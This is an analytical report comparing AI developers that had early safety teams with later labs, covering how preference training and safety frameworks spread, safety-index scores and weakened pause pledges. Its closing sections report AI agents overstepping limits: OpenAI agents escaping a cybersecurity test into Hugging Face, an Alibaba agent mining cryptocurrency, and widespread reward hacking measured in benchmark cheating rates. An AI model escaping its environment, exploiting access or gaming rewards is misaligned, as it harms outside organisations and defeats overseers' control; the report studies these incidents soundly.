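| *Qwen Technical Report* | OpenAI and DeepMind's method; reward-model pretraining from Anthropic | Alibaba's own examples | None reported |
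| Jiang and colleagues | None | Optional prompt based on Llama 2's | None reported |
| *Mixtral of Experts* | DPO, from Stanford | None reported | None reported |
| *Qwen2 Technical Report* | DPO, with a reward model in a later stage | Examples that follow or break principles | Adapted from Anthropic |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Reward model and DeepSeek's own algorithm | None reported | Anthropic's approach, with the model's own votes |

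Zhipu had more sources to draw on by the time it published *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024). The paper cites InstructGPT and an Anthropic study of whether models can correct their own moral failings. It also cites a collection of feedback from Tsinghua University and a safety method from Peking University. By then, a Chinese lab could learn a good deal about preference training from domestic research, although both universities were building on RLHF.

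### From Anthropic's policy to laws

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models, and to define each new level before training a model at the level below.

The table compares that policy with three later texts: the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the EU Code of Practice of July 2025 and California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

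| Subject | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Levels based on dangerous capabilities | Thresholds at which risk becomes intolerable | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Planning ahead | Define the next level in advance | Monitor how close a model is to a threshold | At least one tier that the model hasn't reached | Tiers optional |
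| Stopping | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Don't develop or deploy if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No general duty to stop, but the company must follow its own framework |
| Model weights | Stricter security at each level | Security for unreleased weights | Security against theft | Security for unreleased weights |

The best evidence of copying is the European rule, quoted by METR, that a company must define at least one tier its model hasn't yet reached. This closely resembles Anthropic's promise to define the next level in advance, and it isn't an obvious requirement. The use of thresholds in general is weaker evidence, because engineers and regulators in many industries use them.

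The rule on protecting model weights probably didn't originate in Anthropic's policy. In July 2023, two months before that policy, the White House announced that seven companies would protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The words "unreleased model weights" also appear in the Seoul commitments and SB 53. But the wording alone can't show who thought of the rule, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the seven companies and had negotiated the promise with the government.

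SB 53 requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promises to halt development at some threshold takes a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. Copying the leaders' strictest clause is therefore riskier now than it was when Anthropic wrote its policy.

The people who drafted or advised on these texts are further evidence of how practices spread between labs. In October 2023, less than six weeks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the British government recommended that developers practise "responsible capability scaling". Paul Christiano was then on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce. Jade Leung had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. Before the Seoul summit, both joined the institute that replaced the taskforce.

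Independent experts drafted the European Code after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophic risk, was one of the chairs for the safety chapter. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, had joined staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in writing a 2023 proposal for regulating frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, drawing on a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned from academics and policy experts. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that its requirements would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did.

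This is good evidence that the early teams influenced the central idea of deciding in advance what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous. It doesn't show that they supplied everything else, since SB 53's whistleblower protections and incident-reporting rules have plenty of precedents in other industries.

### Shared tests and evaluators

Outside testers spread practices too, because they work with several labs and publish their methods. METR first published its list of nine components in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, and based it on the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company that had promised a framework by February 2025 could use the list as a template. METR later looked for the same components in the nine frameworks that other companies had published by March 2025.

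METR's tables show how closely the later companies followed the first three. Across nine later companies and nine components, METR found 57 of 81 possible matches in March 2025 and 62, or 77 per cent, that December. Because METR took its list of components from the first three, the count leaves out anything the later companies added. Cohere and Nvidia, for example, include unlawful discrimination, which isn't among the risks METR lists for the first three frameworks.

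Some of the shared tests came from outside the labs. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety worked with Scale AI to help develop MASK, the honesty test that Meta and xAI both use, and a test of hazardous knowledge that appears in xAI's framework. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI before he joined Meta. The two comparison labs' use of MASK is therefore closer to one observation than to two independent ones.

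A shared test can spread a practice even to a company that doesn't care much about the reasons for it, because a poor public score is embarrassing. But such a company may train its model to do well on the test and neglect the problem it measures.

### Compulsion, imitation and professional norms

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three causes for organisations in the same field coming to resemble each other. Governments and powerful partners compel organisations to change, organisations imitate successful ones when they are unsure what works, and professionals with the same training take the same norms to different employers. DiMaggio and Powell warned that these causes are often hard to separate in practice.

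Practices spread among AI developers through government compulsion, imitation, and professional ties. The Chinese government required companies to maintain question banks. The comparison labs' rapid adoption of RLHF after ChatGPT looks like imitation, while context distillation and the shared honesty test spread through researchers' papers and professional contacts. Meta's first safety framework had mixed causes. A promise to governments set its date, but its contents followed the pattern of earlier frameworks.

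Without early safety teams, governments could still have compelled companies to adopt safety practices, though perhaps different ones. Companies would still have imitated their most successful rival, but that rival might have had no safety practices worth imitating. Professional norms would have come from other fields, such as computer security and content moderation, as they did at FAIR.

Organisations can also adopt the form of a practice without its substance. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often set up formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep those structures separate from their everyday work. METR's comparison fits this argument quite well. By December 2025, all nine of the later frameworks included safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Only five stated when the company would halt development,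 and only four committed it to testing models at full capability. These two commitments are the most likely to delay or end a product. Some of the nine companies don't build the most capable models, though, and may have left these commitments out because they seemed unnecessary.

Mistral's safety prompt is another example of a practice whose form was easier to copy than its substance. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that Meta released Llama 2's safety prompt as the default, whereas users of Mistral's official code had to switch theirs on. Both companies could still report good safety results with a prompt in place.

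Meta also delayed the release of the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it hadn't had time to red-team it sufficiently. The larger and smaller versions came out on schedule. The delay is hard to explain as a gesture to outsiders. Red teaming had evidently become part of how Meta decided what to release, at least for that model.

### Products sold as less restricted

Early safety teams could also have made some competitors less careful. Elon Musk had complained that OpenAI was training its models to be "woke". When his company xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it promised that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. This was a selling point only because rival chatbots refused such questions.

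Mistral made Meta's caution look foolish by showing that Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process. In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford went further and began removing refusals from the data used to tune open models, publishing the results as "uncensored". He explained that many open models had inherited their refusals from ChatGPT because they were trained on its answers. ChatGPT's refusals had spread to models whose developers may never have decided to copy them, and had also created demand for models without them.

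Some demand for less restricted models is harmless. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) used a Mistral model to write replies to hate speech, partly because the model had no moderation guardrails and was unlikely to refuse. A model that won't discuss hateful messages can't help answer them. A less restricted product that only corrects a rival's unnecessary refusals isn't a harmful spillover.

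A backlash does harm if it leaves a lab less careful than it would have been without the early teams. This is hard to show for Grok. People were already using software to make fake nude pictures in 2019, so xAI could have found customers for permissive image tools even without rivals to react against. A backlash more plausibly changed how companies advertise their chatbots than what they allowed. Still, a possible backlash means we can't assume that the early teams had a positive influence on every comparison lab.

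### Could others have supplied the same norms?

The evidence of copying shows where the comparison labs got their practices, but governments, academics and civil society groups could have supplied similar norms if the early safety teams had never existed. In January 2023, eight months before Anthropic's policy, the American standards agency NIST published a risk-management framework for AI. It recommended that developers safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can sufficiently manage those risks. Anthropic based its own safety levels on government rules for biological laboratories, which officials could have adapted themselves.

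Academics had also trained machines on human feedback long before OpenAI did, and DPO came from a university. Without the early teams, many of their members would probably have worked on AI risk somewhere else. Christiano could have developed his ideas at Berkeley, where he did his doctorate, and advised the British government from there. On this view, the labs copied from a wider safety field, and it didn't matter much that some of its members worked at OpenAI.

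But working inside the labs gave the early teams access to models that outsiders couldn't have built or tested on their own. Academics without GPT-3 couldn't have produced InstructGPT, and Christiano's group could test GPT-4 before its release only because OpenAI let it. The NIST framework is also much less specific than Anthropic's policy. It doesn't define a catastrophic capability, prescribe a test for one or set a threshold for stopping development.

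Governments also tended to produce different norms where the early teams had less influence. China's first binding rules concentrated on forbidden content. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act concentrated on uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and included no special duties for developers of general-purpose models. These examples suggest that officials would have regulated AI without the early teams, but would have taken longer to ask whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its operators' control.

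Better evidence could change that assessment. A government draft from before 2023 that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, written by officials who had no contact with the early teams, would strongly support the idea that others could have supplied the same norms. So would records showing that the Seoul commitments or the European Code were based directly on nuclear or biosafety rules. A plan by university researchers to test whether language models can help with weapons would also be evidence, if it predated the labs' tests and didn't draw on their work.

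## The size of the gap and its other possible causes

The broadest measure of the overall gap between the two groups of labs is the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. Seven outside reviewers judged nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

Two other ratings are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, such as whether a company states how much risk it will accept. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their training data to their energy use. The individual transparency scores in the table come from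 the project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

| Developer | Overall safety score, 2026 | Framework score, 2025 | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Middle group |
| Zhipu / Z.ai | 0.88 | No framework | Not scored |
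| Alibaba | 0.87 | No framework | 26 (middle group) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 (bottom group) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No framework | 32 (middle group) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No framework | Bottom group |

On the overall safety score, the three labs with early safety teams average 2.32, a C+, and the six comparison labs average 0.75, a D−. The gap is 1.56 points, or about a grade and a half. The labs with early teams also take the top three places. If the labs were independent and the teams made no difference, there would be a 1 in 84 chance of this happening.

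That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The labs aren't independent, and grouping those that share staff or a government can raise the chance to one in ten, as shown earlier. The calculation also assumes that labs were given early safety teams at random. In a drug trial, random assignment makes it unlikely that the treated patients are also much younger or richer than the rest. But the labs' founders chose to hire safety researchers, and whatever led them to do so may also have led to better grades.

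A low probability can therefore make luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the teams from the effect of everything else the three labs have in common. It also doesn't measure the size of the gap. The lowest possible probability for three labs out of nine is one in 84, and it is the same whether they lead by two points or by a hundredth of a point.

### Where the gap is widest

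The Institute gives letter grades for the six domains, which the table converts to numbers and averages for each group. These averages are somewhat too low because the Institute appears to round down. For example, xAI's overall score of 0.65 is an F, which would count as zero here.

| Domain | Labs with early safety teams | Comparison labs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
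| Information sharing | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.33 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Current harms | 2.23 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| Existential safety | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The gap is about two points in each of risk assessment, information sharing and governance. Four comparison labs got an F in risk assessment and four got one in governance, and each F could be off by almost 0.7 of a point. No lab got an F in information sharing, so the gap there is the most certain.

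The gap is narrowest in existential safety, mainly because the leading labs also do badly there. This was the subject the early safety teams worked on. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling far more capable systems. The reviewers placed these three labs above the others because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

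Individual labs' scores are closest in current harms, which covers tests of how models behave, user privacy, and incidents that have already happened. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C− there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Scores in this domain also depend least on what a company chooses to publish, since outsiders can test its models themselves. The 1.43-point gap here is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the wider gap in information sharing.

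### Frameworks and transparency

The labs with early safety teams have a smaller and less consistent lead in framework quality. Stelling and colleagues gave them an average score of 29 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the nine other companies. But Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind. Meta was more explicit about its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind more often left itself room to decide later. Meta and xAI also had the two highest scores for working out how a risk could turn into harm.

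G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24 per cent. SaferAI, the non-profit that did the scoring, had helped G42 with its framework. That is a reason to be cautious about the score, but it also suggests that outside specialists can supply much of what a framework needs. Even Anthropic's 34 per cent is well below the 51 per cent that a company would get by combining the best parts of all twelve frameworks.

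A good framework also doesn't guarantee good conduct. xAI had promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 exceeded the capability thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published a month later, omitted them.

The transparency scores hardly separate labs that had early safety teams from labs that didn't. The middle tier, which averages 36 out of 100, includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but also Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Mistral and xAI are in the bottom tier, which averages 15. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, mostly sell to businesses. Rankings also change quickly. Of the six companies that the project has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

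An early safety team evidently doesn't make a company open about its training data or energy use. But the transparency scores also suggest that the safety index measures more than general openness. DeepSeek scores 32 on transparency, close to the middle group's average, but fails the safety index.

### What the safety index rewards

Disclosure about safety in particular still matters a great deal, because reviewers cannot grade a company's testing, however thorough, if it publishes nothing. Leaving out information sharing reduces the average gap across the domains only from 1.68 to 1.63 points, but most of the other domains also depend on published documents.

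The Institute's survey makes this problem worse. All three labs with early safety teams answered it in 2026, but Meta and Z.ai were the only comparison labs that did. Those two average 1.10, and the four comparison labs that didn't answer average 0.58. Answering is also one of the index's indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit for that as well as the chance to explain itself. But companies that do more safety work may also be more willing to talk about it, in which case not answering is some evidence of doing less. The index can't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

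The criteria partly come from the same community that staffed the early teams. The index counts whether companies have a strategy for existential risk, publish alignment research and mentor outside safety researchers. It also counts whether they endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the Institute, for a ban on developing superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long advocated strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A lab that hired from this community ten years ago therefore has an advantage on the index.

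The index is therefore reasonable evidence of which labs do what safety researchers recommend, but weaker evidence that those labs are safer, because that depends on whether the recommendations work. The reviewers don't seem to favour the top-scoring labs out of loyalty, though, since they gave none of them more than a D+ on existential safety.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which should reduce this kind of bias. Anthropic and OpenAI still came first and second. But the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own framework grades, so the two ratings don't fully confirm each other.

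Mistral complained that the index favours closed models. It also told Axios that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on it. Some of the index's indicators are hard for an open-weight developer to meet, such as preventing customers from training the safeguards out of a model. But most of the governance indicators have nothing to do with open weights, and Mistral got an F on governance too.

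### Chinese rules and undisclosed tests

China's regulations both raise and lower its companies' grades. They raise them because companies get credit for doing what the law requires. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers for the previous edition praised China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected these regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The grades are therefore too high as a measure of what these companies would do voluntarily. China Media Project also finds that the Chinese standards encode the Communist Party's control of information, so compliance doesn't always mean safety in the sense used here.

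The regulations can also lower the grades. Chinese companies often prepare for draft laws and official standards that aren't yet binding, while American ones make more voluntary commitments. Reviewers who expect public, voluntary policies may therefore miss some of what a Chinese company does. The Institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules.

The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reports that some people in the Chinese industry reject the comparison. They say Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and that nobody should judge them through a Western lens. This is a fair objection to grading them on American-style voluntary pledges. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, because the harm would be much the same in any country. According to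 tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*, a secondhand account, former DeepSeek researcher Tu Jinhao complained on a podcast that most computing power goes into training models and too little attention goes to safety.

Chinese companies may also test more than they publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of those 31 had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control together.

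SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count doesn't measure a gap between the two countries. The percentage is also low partly because of how the firm counted. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the firm didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, and that it warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety. DeepSeek states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and red teaming. Nobody outside the company can check the anonymous claim, mentioned earlier, that it also tests privately for frontier risks.

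If the claim were true and DeepSeek's private testing deserved the same C+ as the leaders', DeepSeek's overall score would rise by at most 0.38 points, from 0.47 to 0.85, because risk assessment is only one of six domains. If every comparison lab deserved a C+ for risk assessment, the gap between the two groups would still be about 1.2 points. Undisclosed testing could explain part of the gap, but not most of it unless these companies also hide much of their other safety work.

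### Comparing more similar labs

The early safety teams are one of several differences between the groups. A rough way to check the others is to keep only the comparison labs that resemble the leaders in some respect. For each such subset, the table shows the gap from the leaders' average of 2.32.

| Comparison labs included | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| Began before 2023: Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai | 1.02 | 1.29 |
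| American: Meta, xAI | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Mostly closed models: xAI | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| Answered the survey: Meta, Z.ai | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Meta alone | 1.32 | 1.00 |

The gap remains whichever labs are included. But some of these averages depend on a single company, and the table can't correct for several differences between labs at once.

**Founders' beliefs.** Founders who worried about safety could have produced both the early teams and the later practices, but xAI also had a worried founder and scores only 0.65. The reviewers noticed a gap between what Elon Musk has said about safety and what his company does, so his beliefs may have had little effect on xAI's practices. Mistral is consistent with the explanation, since its leaders dismiss severe risks and it has the lowest score.

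Meta and xAI also show how much a lab's current choices matter. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although neither company's early history had changed. Meta had new leadership, and the reviewers found that it had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey. The Institute had also added an indicator for major safety incidents, which counted against xAI because Grok had generated sexualised images.

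The change in rank exaggerates how much the grades moved. Meta and xAI both had a D in the winter edition, and by summer Meta had a D+ and xAI an F. New leaders can evidently change a company's grade within months, even if it had no early safety team. But Meta is still 0.69 points behind Google DeepMind.

Distance from the frontier could explain part of the gap, because a company with weaker models has less reason to test for dangerous capabilities. When the US government's CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it estimated that American models lead Chinese ones by roughly eight months. That could explain why a Chinese lab adopts a practice eight months late, but not why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still had no safety framework nearly three years after Anthropic adopted one. Distance also explains little of the gap in governance, which is almost as wide as the gap in risk assessment, because a company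 doesn't need a powerful model to write a whistleblower policy.

Comparing only equally advanced labs could also hide some of the early safety teams' influence. Some of OpenAI's early safety researchers also helped build its models, so the early teams may be part of the reason these labs lead. If that lead gives the labs more to test and more money for testing, the comparison would leave out the teams' indirect effect on testing.

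**Open weights.** The three leaders keep their strongest models closed, while most of the comparison labs publish the weights of many of theirs, so the effect of openness is hard to separate from that of an early safety team. xAI comes closest to being a closed developer without an early team, and it scores slightly below the comparison group's average. Meta's 2025 framework scored higher than Google DeepMind's, even though Meta planned to keep publishing weights. Openness may therefore affect particular indicators without explaining the whole gap. Early safety researchers' fear of misuse could also partly explain the decision to keep models closed, although that decision suits a company that sells access to its models.

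**Age and size.** The three comparison labs founded in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the lowest scores of the nine. They average 0.48, compared with 1.02 for the older comparison labs. A young company has had less time to write policies and hire people to carry them out, so age probably accounts for some of the overall gap. It can't account for all of it, because Anthropic is two years younger than Z.ai and scores three times as high. Size by itself seems to matter less. Alibaba is one of China's biggest technology companies, but it scores almost the same as Z.ai, which began as a university start-up.

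**Jurisdiction.** The three Chinese labs average 0.74 overall, and Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, but the two groups differ by domain in ways that fit what each government requires. On the converted grades, the Chinese labs average 1.37 in current harms, while the other three average 0.23. This is consistent with China's binding rules, which mostly concern what an application does to its users. In risk assessment, the Chinese labs all got an F, while Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−.

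Labs in China can study severe risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 tests covered seven kinds of risk, including self-replication and strategic deception, and used both early-warning and intolerable levels. Mistral came last in the grades despite being based in Europe and subject to the EU's AI Act.

The best-matched pair is probably Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division. Both belong to huge American advertising companies, and both began their AI research before 2015. Google DeepMind scores 0.69 points higher than Meta on the safety index but one percentage point lower on the quality of its framework. This is much weaker evidence that early teams mattered than the 1.56-point gap between the two groups. But by 2026 Meta had its own safety staff and had borrowed tests from the leaders, so the two would probably have differed more a few years earlier.

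### Weakened pledges

The leaders have not kept all the practices that set them apart. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors did. The 34 per cent that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy is for the version before this change. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a risky model without similar safeguards. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled its earlier commitments.

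An obvious reading is that the early teams had less influence than it seemed. Their labs made strong promises while the danger was remote, then relaxed them once stopping could have meant losing their lead. If so, a policy written by safety researchers doesn't guarantee what a company will do under commercial pressure.

The comparison labs may also have helped to weaken the pledges. A company's promise to pause adds little safety if its competitors carry on, and Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made a detailed promise of this kind. Practices can spread from the comparison labs to the leaders as well as the reverse, so the leaders might have kept stricter rules if all their rivals had also employed early safety teams. The reviewers thought that pledges conditional on competitors' behaviour encouraged a race to the bottom. But only labs that made pledges can be criticised for weakening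 them, and Anthropic still has the highest framework grade in the index.

The leaders are still open to stopping. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but none offered to go first. In December *AI #197*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reported that Amodei had proposed what AI laws should contain and had described steps Anthropic had taken by itself. It also reported that OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded outside evaluators. These steps are more concrete than a conditional call for a pause, but they don't restore a promise to stop.

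### Incidents during tests

Good safety practices don't always produce safe outcomes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* recounts the best-known case, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their closed environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's early safety team evidently didn't prevent this.

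OpenAI identified reward hacking, which its safety researchers had studied for a decade, as a main cause. In 2016 researchers including Amodei trained an agent to play a boat-racing game in which it earned points for hitting targets. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same three targets, which scored more than finishing the race. OpenAI knew about the problem early but still had no reliable way to prevent it in much more capable agents.

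Agents at comparison labs have also misbehaved. One at Alibaba mined cryptocurrency, and other Chinese technical papers describe agents that exploited their network access or crashed internal systems. None of the papers Colville examined reports a break-in at another organisation.

Having fewer known incidents doesn't show that the comparison labs are safer. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai also removed a public list of software flaws its model had found, and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Labs with weaker agents are less likely to cause a break-in, and a lab that never tests its agents' hacking skills can't have an accident during such a test. OpenAI and Anthropic may have more known incidents partly because they have stronger models, run more ambitious tests and disclose more.

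Harm to users is equally hard to compare. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to users' deaths, and reviewers counted these cases against both companies. The reviewers also criticised Meta over children's safety and xAI over Grok's sexualised images. The companies have very different numbers of users, so counting lawsuits or scandals doesn't give a rate of harm per user.

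Independent tests of models avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best scores on reward hacking, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, while an open-weight model from Z.ai was among the worst. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, though its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

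DeepSeek's more recent models may also be better than its grade suggests. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, found large improvements in version 4.1. The model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas, although it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its rules. Global Times is state-run and the article gives no scores, so this is weak evidence of how large the improvement was.

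Google's results in the Gray Swan tests don't fit a simple division between the two groups. Its Gemini 4 Argon model was the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in its input, failing in 2.3 per cent of cases. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, from one of its cheaper lines, cheated in 62.8 per cent of the reward-hacking cases, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7.
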